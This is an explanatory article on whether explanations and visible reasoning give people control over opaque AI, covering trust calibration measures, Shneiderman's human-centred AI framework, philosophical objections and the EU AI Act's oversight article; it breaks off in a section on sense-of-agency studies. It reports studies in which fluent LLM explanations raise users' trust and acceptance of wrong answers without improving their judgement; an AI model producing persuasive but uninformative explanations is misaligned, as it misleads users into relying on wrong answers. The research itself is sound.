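# Human control over opaque AI systems: whether explanations and visible reasoning support it

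## What opacity, control and calibrated trust mean, and how they are measured

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people who use a system, or live with its decisions, to direct, correct or stop it, or to contest what it does. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot see or follow how the systems reach their outputs. Human-centred AI, a design approach whose best-known framework comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, aims to combine high automation with high human control. Its supporters hold that people lose control over systems they cannot understand, and that making a system's reasoning accessible restores that control and gives people confidence they can justify. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have examined parts of that claim, but they do not always mean the same thing by control or trust.

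Suppose someone with high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with the tablets they already take. The chatbot's language model (a program that generates text from patterns in its training data) replies that a dose or two will be fine and adds three paragraphs of reasons that read well. The person is not a pharmacist and the surgery is shut, so they must decide for themselves whether to act on the answer. Researchers would call those three paragraphs an explanation, because they use the word for any information a person gets about why a system gave an output, whether or not it describes what really produced that output.

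### Three sources of opacity

The person in this case does not understand the AI system for several reasons at once, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) distinguishes three of them. The first is secrecy, since an institution may not disclose that it uses an AI system or how the system works. The second is the user's lack of expertise, which can make even a public explanation useless to the person who needs it. The third is the model's complexity. Even highly trained specialists may be unable to understand a machine-learning system, because it adjusts its own procedure over many rounds of trial and error and nobody writes the result down as rules.

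Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A disclosure law addresses secrecy but not complexity, and plain language helps laypeople only if someone has an accurate account to translate. A single product can also be opaque for more than one reason. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users a model's actual reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before its final answer. Users get what looks like a summary instead. Publishing the whole trace would end that secrecy, but the trace is itself an output of the model, and the computation that produced it would be as hard to follow as before.

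Opacity is also relative to a person, and it comes in degrees. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. One thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in the second or in its probability. If better references would have got an applicant the job, then the references explain the rejection, however the software encodes them. Someone can grasp this kind of explanation without knowing the mechanism, just as they can know that turning a knob raises the volume without knowing anything about amplifiers. So transparency need not require users to follow a neural network's calculations number by number, which would be infeasible.

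The person with the headache also doesn't know any pharmacology, which is a separate problem from opacity. A pharmacist could check the chatbot's answer in a minute without knowing how language models work, while the engineer who trained the model might be unable to check it at all. The knowledge needed to judge an output can therefore be different from the knowledge needed to understand the system.

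### Control and the feeling of control

On this account, understanding and control seem closely related, because knowing what causes an outcome means knowing what to change to get a different one. Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms keep the people they affect from knowing effective ways to influence their outcomes. That seems right as a claim about knowledge. Understanding often helps people control a system, but how much it helps depends on what else they can do. A driver who learns that their age raised their insurance premium understands the decision well enough but can do nothing about it. Someone can also have control without understanding, as when a passenger stops a train by pulling the emergency handle without knowing how brakes work.

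Control in this sense is a person's actual ability to bring something about. It differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its outcome. Psychologists ask people to rate this feeling, or infer it from intentional binding, a tendency to perceive one's own action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. People can have the feeling without having control, as when a pedestrian presses a disconnected crossing button just before the lights change and may well feel responsible for the change.

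People can also have control and not use it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later research builds on, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew could have taken over at any point but didn't know they needed to. An override is only as useful as the operator's ability to tell when to use it, which is why researchers who study control put so much effort into testing whether people can tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

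### Trust, reliance and why more trust is not better trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on what the system says. A person's trust and reliance can differ. Someone with a headache may take the ibuprofen a chatbot suggested despite serious misgivings, while someone who thinks highly of the chatbot may still ring a pharmacist.

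Both can also be too high or too low. Along with the cruise ship, Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot while it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." This goal is usually called calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

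Greater trust can be very different from calibrated trust. In a made-up example, a system gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a user decides which to accept. The user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What the user sees | Accepts, of 60 right | Accepts, of 40 wrong | Accepts in all | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 | 16 | 58 | 66 |
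| A persuasive explanation | 51 | 24 | 75 | 67 |
| An informative explanation | 51 | 10 | 61 | 81 |

With the persuasive explanation, the user accepts 17 more answers but makes only one more correct judgement. A designer who measured only acceptance or users' stated trust would probably report a success. With the informative explanation, total acceptance rises only from 58 to 61, but the user makes 15 more correct judgements by accepting nine more right answers and six fewer wrong ones.

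The user makes one more correct judgement in the persuasive case because they accept more answers and most answers are right, not because they judge more skilfully. Suppose only 40 of the 100 answers were right but the user's habits stayed the same (they accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without the explanation, and 85% and 60% with it). The explanation would then reduce correct judgements from 64 to 58. Whether it looks mildly helpful or plainly harmful therefore depends on how often the system is right, even when its effect on the user is the same.

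### Measures of discrimination

For this reason, the most useful experiments report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can be roughly measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates. In the example, that difference is 30 percentage points with no explanation, 25 with the persuasive explanation and 60 with the informative one.

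The drop from 30 to 25 may not mean that users became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because a simple difference can change when people just become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology, separates this willingness from the ability to tell the answers apart, which it measures with d′. One converts each acceptance rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. The result is 0.78 without an explanation, 0.78 with the persuasive one and 1.71 with the informative one. The persuasive explanation lowered the user's threshold for accepting an answer but didn't change their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

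Palod and colleagues tested people in roughly the position of the person with the headache. They asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, which is not much better than chance. (Each condition had 25 people judging eight problems each, so differences of a few points mean little.) The team also reports false trust, its term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the 100-answer example, false trust would be 28%, 32% and 16%. The measure is intuitive, but it depends heavily on how often the system is right. With a system that was right 95 times in 100, the user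 who accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would show false trust of about 3%, despite being no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Acceptance is also a weak measure because a person who agrees with a machine may have already held the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, the researchers recorded each participant's own answer, then showed the AI's advice and let the participant revise the answer. They could then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite bad advice. This is a better test when people have an initial opinion, but someone who has no idea whether two medicines can be safely combined can only accept or reject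 the advice.

The review also found little agreement on what to measure. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 of the 22 studies. As the 100-answer example shows, this accuracy can barely change while overreliance rises by half. Thirteen studies measured overreliance and eight measured under-reliance. Twenty used lay participants, often on tasks unrelated to their own work.

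### Measures of confidence

Many researchers ask users to rate their confidence in an answer, say from 0 to 100, while others ask for a yes or no. A user's ratings can match the system's accuracy on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a user who has learned that the system is right 60% of the time might give all 100 answers a confidence of 60. The average rating would be exactly right, but the user would not know which 40 answers to reject.

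Statisticians would call that user well calibrated, but calibrated trust in the sense above also requires discrimination. Lee and See distinguished the two ideas, using "calibration" for the match between trust and capability and "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. They added "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system and follows moment-to-moment changes in its performance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* makes a similar distinction for language models' confidence in their own answers.

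*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has discrimination (the ability to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones) typical of the published literature. The model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

The standard measure of discrimination from confidence ratings is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The user who says 60 every time scores 0.5, and the simulated model above scores 0.71.

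Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the AUC to compare people with the models they were judging. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. In a further experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence, but people told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with a bare statement of how sure the model was (0.57). This result matches the persuasive row of the table, except that it concerns confidence rather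 than acceptance.

Calibration bias is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law-school admission test, with an AI assistant to help. Participants who saw only the assistant's answers, with no reasoning, were on average about 81% confident and solved about 62% of the problems, a bias of 0.19. A bias near zero can hide poor calibration, because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out. Steyvers and colleagues therefore grouped ratings of similar confidence, took the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more ratings.

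The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Because the errors are squared, one confident mistake can raise the score more than several hesitant ones. A person who says 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of how many answers are right. The user who says 60% every time about a system that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is only slightly better because they know little about whether any particular answer is right. The answer-only participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues averaged 0.289, which is worse than they would have scored by always saying 50%.

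However, those two experiments measured confidence in different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Fernandes and colleagues mainly asked how sure participants were of their own response after help from the model, and only the groups that saw some reasoning also rated the model's answer. The two ratings should be nearly the same for a person who copies the model, but a person who overrules the model because they think it is wrong should rate its answer low and their own high. Overconfidence in one's own work therefore does not prove excessive trust in the system, and applying results from one question to the other requires an argument.

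A user who recognizes that a model's answer is probably wrong can reject it or ask someone else, but may still lack the knowledge to correct it. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The team then looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Discrimination and calibration improved, but the accuracy of participants' own answers did not.

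### Why trust questionnaires can mislead

Asking people how much they trust a system is far easier than any of this, and the ratings are of some use. Lee and See describe work with simulated industrial plants in which an equation modeling changes in trust over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. But how much people rely on a system doesn't show whether they rely on it at the right times.

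How much people rely on a system may not match how much they trust it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust helps to form an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Self-confidence and workload also affect reliance. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to keep manual control, and in a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. People with several tasks miss failures that they would catch if monitoring were their only job. An operator may also trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

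With a chatbot, effort probably has the opposite effect, because asking is easy. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, found that they trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on AI more. The students considered experts more knowledgeable, but social barriers discouraged them from asking experts questions. The students were describing their own behavior, so the study is better evidence of why trust and reliance differ than of how often they do.

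People's trust in a system also depends on things that have little to do with its competence. Lee and See cite experiments in which cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy, and a formal photograph of the author did the same for a research article. A fluent explanation could plausibly increase trust in a similar way. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw a summary of the model's reasoning rated their trust at 3.83 out of 5, against 3.61 for people who saw only its answers, but the two groups solved about the same number of problems out of ten (6.11 and 6.18 respectively).

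## The human-centred AI argument and the philosophical case for and against it

The idea that people gain control over machines by understanding them comes partly from a design debate in which explanations were a fairly minor topic. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects engineers' long-held assumption that the more a machine does, the less its user controls, and sets out a framework for highly automated machines that people still control. The wider argument about opaque systems relies on explanations much more than he does, and philosophers dispute most of its steps.

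### Shneiderman's framework

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank expressed the trade-off as a now well-known scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it acts on its own suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars, from no automation to full autonomy, work in the same way. A designer who uses such a scale gives up some human control with each increase in automation. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

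Shneiderman replaces the single ten-level scale of automation with two axes, one for how much the machine does by itself and one for how much the person controls. The ten levels arguably mixed the two. The computer does the same work at levels 5 and 6, but at level 5 it acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects.

The two axes produce four quadrants. Shneiderman gives everyday examples of each, and also describes four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief.

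| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents overdoses. | A phone camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, and sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose. |
| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine. A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times. | An airbag, a pacemaker. The machine sets doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

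The top-right design keeps the trigger because sensors cannot measure how much pain someone feels. Patients would also learn why their medication limits matter, while staff in a control centre monitored hundreds of pumps and reviewed the records. Pain relief suits the framework very well because the patient supplies the one fact the machine lacks. The person who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen is in a weaker position, because they can name their tablets but know little else that would help them correct a bad answer.

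Shneiderman thinks high automation with high human control is often the goal, but not always. An airbag has to open before a person could react, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves. He recommends the combination mainly for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances.

He also warns against going too far along either axis. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Because the designers believed the software could not fail, the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed.

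Excessive human control leaves people free to make fatal mistakes. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. Some cars will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and a jet's reverse thrust works only when a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. Interlocks take options away, so Shneiderman does not want to maximise human control in every case.

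The control axis is the weaker part of the framework. Shneiderman has no measure for it and names objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a product combines high control with high automation or just has many buttons and settings that give users little control.

In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, Adenuga and Dodge (2023) use an old Rube Goldberg cartoon to illustrate the difficulty. A man lifts his soup spoon, which sets off a chain of strings, a toucan and a rocket that ends with a napkin wiping his chin. His chin would end up just as clean if he started the machine with a button, but he would have more control because the wiping would at least be voluntary. If he held the napkin himself, the result would again be the same, but he could also choose the direction and how long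 to wipe.

So automation may leave people in control of whether and when something happens but reduce their control over how it happens. Lift passengers rarely care how the lift reaches their floor, but someone whose software drafts a letter of condolence may care a good deal about how it is written. Adding controls is not a complete solution, since Adenuga and Dodge expect the benefit to level off, or even reverse, once there are too many to manage.

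### Direct manipulation and the debate with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman had defended similar values for almost forty years. In the early 1980s he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once, as when someone drags a file into a folder instead of typing a command. The design rules in his 2020 paper likewise say that designers should keep the objects of interest visible, make actions quick and reversible, and give feedback after each one.

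In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents that learned a user's habits and then acted on the user's behalf, for instance by sorting their mail. Maes argued that people faced more information than they could handle item by item and would have to delegate some of the work. Shneiderman replied that agents would be hard to predict and would blur who was responsible for the result. He thought good visual displays would let people find what they wanted for themselves. Their positions overlapped, because Maes saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that users had to be able to understand and control them.

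Shneiderman welcomes high automation in the 2020 framework, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what a computer should be. Shneiderman rejects the idea that it is a teammate or partner. A summary also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022) argues that designers go wrong when they apply lessons from the science of imitating people to products whose users might be better served by something comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

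This background helps explain why he prefers interfaces that people can explore beforehand to explanations that come afterwards. In the 2020 paper he mentions explainability only briefly, and most of his examples give users control in other ways. A phone camera, for instance, shows the picture before the user takes it.

He makes the preference explicit in later work, with a loan application as one example. In one design, the system rejects the applicant and then gives a reason. In the other, the applicant can move sliders for things like income and loan size before applying, and see how the outcome changes.

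The sliders let applicants ask their own questions instead of depending on whichever reason the system gives. But exploration works best when people can recognize a good result. Photographers can usually tell whether they like the picture on the screen. The person with the headache could ask the chatbot about other painkillers and doses, but would learn only how its answers vary, not whether any of them is right.

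### The argument in steps

The wider argument is meant to cover such cases, in which people cannot judge an output just by looking at it. It can be set out as four premises:

1. People can control a system only if they understand it.
2. Explanations give people that understanding.
3. People who understand a system have calibrated trust in it.
4. People who have calibrated trust and some means of acting on it have control.

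If the last three premises are true, adding good explanations and an override to an opaque system gives its users control. If the first premise is also true, there is no other way to give them control.

Hattab (2026) defends a strong version of the first premise in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*. To act as the cause of an event, a person has to form an intention, carry it out, and then perceive and understand what happened. Hattab argues that a complex AI system can break the link between intention and outcome, because users are unsure what the system is doing and what their own intervention will do.

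His opening example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators saw the message "Malfunction 54", which they could not interpret. They had learned from frequent minor faults to ignore such messages, so they carried on and repeated lethal doses. They could have stopped, but they did not know what state the machine was in. Knowing that takes much less than understanding how its software worked, so the example supports the first premise only if "understand" is meant in this weaker sense.

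Adenuga and Dodge are more cautious about what explanations achieve. In their account, a person thinks ahead, acts and then observes the outcome. An explanation can improve the thinking ahead, so the next attempt works better. They therefore call explanation one of several possible first steps towards agency, and suggest that people who learn by tinkering also need controls to experiment with. They also point out that researchers have no direct measure of how much agency a user had, and that questionnaires record only how much the user perceived.

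Hattab thinks most current explanations fail even as a first step. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP score how much each feature of the input contributed to a prediction. If a diagnostic model gives fever a high score, a doctor learns that the model associates fever with the disease, but not whether the fever caused the disease or something else caused both. This complaint is fair if the doctor wants to know how to treat the patient, but less convincing if the doctor only wants to know whether the model relied on something irrelevant, since a feature score might reveal that without any causal knowledge.

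Fewer writers than one might expect firmly defend the claim that understanding produces calibrated trust. Adenuga and Dodge come close when they write that people who do not understand a model usually cannot assess it or rely on it appropriately. Vaassen cites studies in which plausible explanations increased people's trust, but higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

Shneiderman relies mainly on institutions instead. He wants auditors, regulators, professional bodies and insurers to examine systems independently, and he prefers the word "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. Hattab considers trust the wrong goal and would judge an interface by how well the person and the system perform together.

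There is more agreement that people need some means to act. Hattab compares his ideal interface to a cockpit, where people can change things, rather than a dashboard, where they can only read them. It would let users override a decision, tell the system to ignore a feature, or run it again on a different hypothesis.

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that an explanation increases a user's sense of agency, and that this increase makes the system more acceptable to the user. They did not test this proposal, but they cite laboratory studies of how automation changes felt control. Acceptance matters to them because operators may never switch on a system they do not accept. They also acknowledge that felt control can be illusory, and they write that designers who create such an illusion have to weigh the obvious ethical problems against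 benefits such as keeping an operator engaged enough to notice failures.

This proposal does not require users to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A persuasive explanation could succeed by the proposal's standards if it made people feel in charge and accept more answers, good and bad alike, but it would fail to calibrate their trust. Evidence for one chain is therefore not by itself evidence for the other, even though both begin with an explanation and researchers describe the benefits of both in terms of control.

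### Whether control requires understanding

Medicine provides the best-known case against the first premise. The philosopher Alex John London, one of the critics of transparency whom Vaassen discusses, pointed out in 2019 that doctors often use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain. Doctors and patients can still use these drugs sensibly because trials and long experience have shown roughly what they do.

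A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. If the same applies to AI, hospitals should spend less effort on getting explanations from AI systems and more on testing them. They would approve a system for one specific task, compare it with standard care on patients like their own, and keep checking its accuracy once it is in use.

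Both sides often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A doctor who used the score to decide who could go home might have caused a death. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and adjust.

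This example can also be read as an argument for better testing, though the case for opening up the model looks strong. The network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the danger came from using that prediction to decide who needs care. A hospital that had tested the system as a tool for deciding whom to send home might have found the problem without inspecting the weights. The weights alone would not have explained the pattern either, since only someone who knew about the admissions policy could see why asthma appears protective. Still, someone has to think of running the right test, and an odd-looking weight is a good prompt to do so.

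Demonstrated reliability has two limits as a substitute for understanding. It is measured across many outputs, so a doctor cannot use it to identify which ones are wrong. It also requires a defined task to test. A hospital can test a program that reads retinal scans on thousands of them, but people ask a chatbot about subjects as different as ibuprofen, tenancy law and bicycle repair. Nobody can validate the chatbot for every question a user might ask, and its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its record on another.

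Critics of explainability have said that preferring interpretable but less accurate systems may amount to a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that preferring accurate black boxes may be one too. They argue that patients benefit from a system only if doctors use it, and use it well, and that doctors may do better with a slightly less accurate system that they can interpret. If so, accuracy alone does not show which system is better for patients.

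This is a good reply, but it turns a philosophical disagreement into an empirical one, because it is persuasive only if doctors decide better with interpretable systems. Grote takes a similarly practical view in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it came from, or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. Possible remedies include explanations, evidence of reliability, and models simple enough to interpret from the start.

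A more sweeping objection is that opacity is not really a single problem. "Interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say when anyone has solved the problem. People who ask for interpretability usually want something more specific, such as accuracy or freedom from bias, and may be able to check for that directly. An employer who worries that software discriminates against women can compare how it treats otherwise identical applications from women and men.

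Vaassen grants nearly all of this. He imagines that everyone who wants a government job has to fill in a questionnaire for an algorithm called GOV-1. It selects better candidates than any human panel or rival program. Applicants can ask for a second decision from a system that does not use AI, the government answers for any mistakes, and the public trusts the arrangement. But nobody can tell applicants how GOV-1 weighs their answers. A student who hopes for a government career does not know whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange, or whether it was a mistake to give up a role in the student union for an extra maths credit.

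The student has lost some autonomy, by which Vaassen means the ability to shape one's life through plans and deliberate action. Nobody has treated the student unfairly, and further tests of GOV-1's accuracy would not help. The student also becomes less responsible for the outcome, because intending to qualify no longer reliably leads to qualifying.

Some critics complain that calls for transparency hold machines to a higher standard than people, because nobody asks how the brains of hiring committee members work. Vaassen can accept the comparison, because a committee that never told applicants what it was looking for would do the same harm as GOV-1.

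To plan ahead, applicants need to know which changes in their answers would reliably change GOV-1's decision. They might learn, for example, that candidates without a degree succeed only with an exceptional test score. Learning that some detail of a social media username raises one narrow group's chances by 0.02% would be useless to them. Outsiders can look for the useful patterns by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the system's internals.

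Such methods may get some patterns wrong, and Vaassen regards it as an open question how often they find the true causes. He also doubts that one standard explanation would serve everyone, because the easiest change for one person, such as moving house, may not be possible for another.

People who are told what a system rewards may learn to imitate it. If exchange programmes predict good civil servants only because curious people choose them, GOV-1 will become less accurate once every ambitious applicant goes on one. That is a reason to weigh autonomy against accuracy, but it hardly justifies ignoring autonomy.

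Vaassen and the defenders of tested reliability disagree less than they seem to, because they have different people in mind. The student wants to influence a decision, which nobody can do deliberately without some idea of what affects it. A doctor with a scan, or someone with a headache, wants to know whether an output is true, and good evidence that the system is reliable on exactly that kind of question may be enough. The first premise is therefore plausible for people who want to change an outcome, but doubtful for those who only have to decide whether to rely on one.

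### Whether understanding is enough

Even people who need to understand a system may gain little from understanding it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticize the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. One of the ten limitations they describe in transparency as an ideal is that it can be disconnected from power. People who learn exactly how a system wrongs them may still be powerless to change it, like a driver who knows that their age raised their insurance premium.

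Adenuga and Dodge illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary ride-hailing app that lets drivers veto passengers. A passenger who lives in a remote area, or whose name suggests a particular background, waits a long time while one driver after another declines. The app could report each veto and the reason for it. Adenuga and Dodge ask why it should explain anything if the passenger has no satisfying action to take. They also think the case for explaining gets stronger as the waits get longer, so they evidently believe people can be owed an explanation they cannot use.

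They list four things that determine how much control a person has in an environment. Relevant actions have to be available and have to affect the outcome. The person also has to be able to predict what an action will do and trace an outcome back to its cause. Explanations can help with prediction and tracing, but they cannot add an action that the designer left out or make an ineffective action affect the outcome.

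Knowledge that is useless to one person may still be useful to a group. Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, replaced a pay calculation that its workers could follow with an opaque algorithm. Workers sent screenshots of their payment histories to a tool called the Shipt Calculator, which pooled them and showed workers how their pay had changed. A single worker would have struggled to find the pattern or act on it. Adenuga and Dodge mention that similar events at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to a class-action lawsuit and changes to its system of pay and tips. If explanations gave people power there, it was probably because people could organize and sue.

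In debates about autonomous weapons, many people had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without agreeing what the phrase meant. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

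The software on the Boeing 737 MAX arguably failed both the tracking and tracing conditions. It did not track the relevant facts, because a false sensor reading made it push the nose down when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. It failed tracing because the pilots had no training in overriding it and the designers, who knew all about it, misjudged how it could fail. Better information in the cockpit would have helped with tracing and might have saved lives by prompting a pilot to switch the software off, but it would not have made the software respond to the right facts.

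On this account, an employee who approves every output without understanding what the system can do adds very little control, however prominent the approve button. But an airbag can be under meaningful human control even though its user neither understands nor directs it, as long as it responds to real crashes and its engineers understand it and answer for it. That seems right for airbags but is less reassuring for chatbots, because the person with the headache may have no control even if an engineer does. Shneiderman wants the people who use a system to have control, and the two conditions do not guarantee that.

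### The argument in European law

European institutions have adopted much of the stepwise argument. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for trustworthy AI, with human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements and transparency as the fourth. In the passage Vaassen quotes, the group asks that people be able to understand and trace an AI system's decisions. The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives opacity as one reason for the law. Often nobody can find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

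Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

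- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, for example with interpretation tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

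The list contains every element of the argument. Overseers have to understand the system, keep their trust in check and have the means to act. The duty to keep trust in check is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. A recruiter with 300 applications to review before lunch may know about automation bias and accept the software's ranking anyway.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this clause, criticizes the uneven division of responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that deploy them. It also concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The recruiter's workload is part of the context, and the employer sets it.

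For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act adds a safeguard that depends much less on understanding the system. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could be especially serious.

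Article 14 gives these abilities to overseers, not to the people the decisions affect. A student who faced GOV-1 would gain little from it, even if the officials in charge understood the system well. Vaassen made a similar complaint about the transparency rules in the Commission's original proposal, which would have informed the organizations that use AI but not the applicants they reject. The final Act also contains a limited right to an explanation, in a separate article.

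Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, as of the page's last update in October 2026, had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

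## Laboratory studies of the feeling of control

Pagliari and colleagues propose that an explanation makes people feel more in control. Psychologists can test this because they had ways of measuring the sense of agency well before they began studying AI. Most of the relevant experiments give volunteers a simple task on a screen, such as steering round another aircraft, avoiding a cloud of dots or moving a cartoon ghost.

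### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers can measure whether people feel in control by asking them to rate, after a trial or block of trials, how far they caused what happened, perhaps from 0 to 4. Because participants already know the result, they may infer their control from it. They may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Moore (2016) adds in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* that people are barely aware of the feeling while they act, so they may have little to report.

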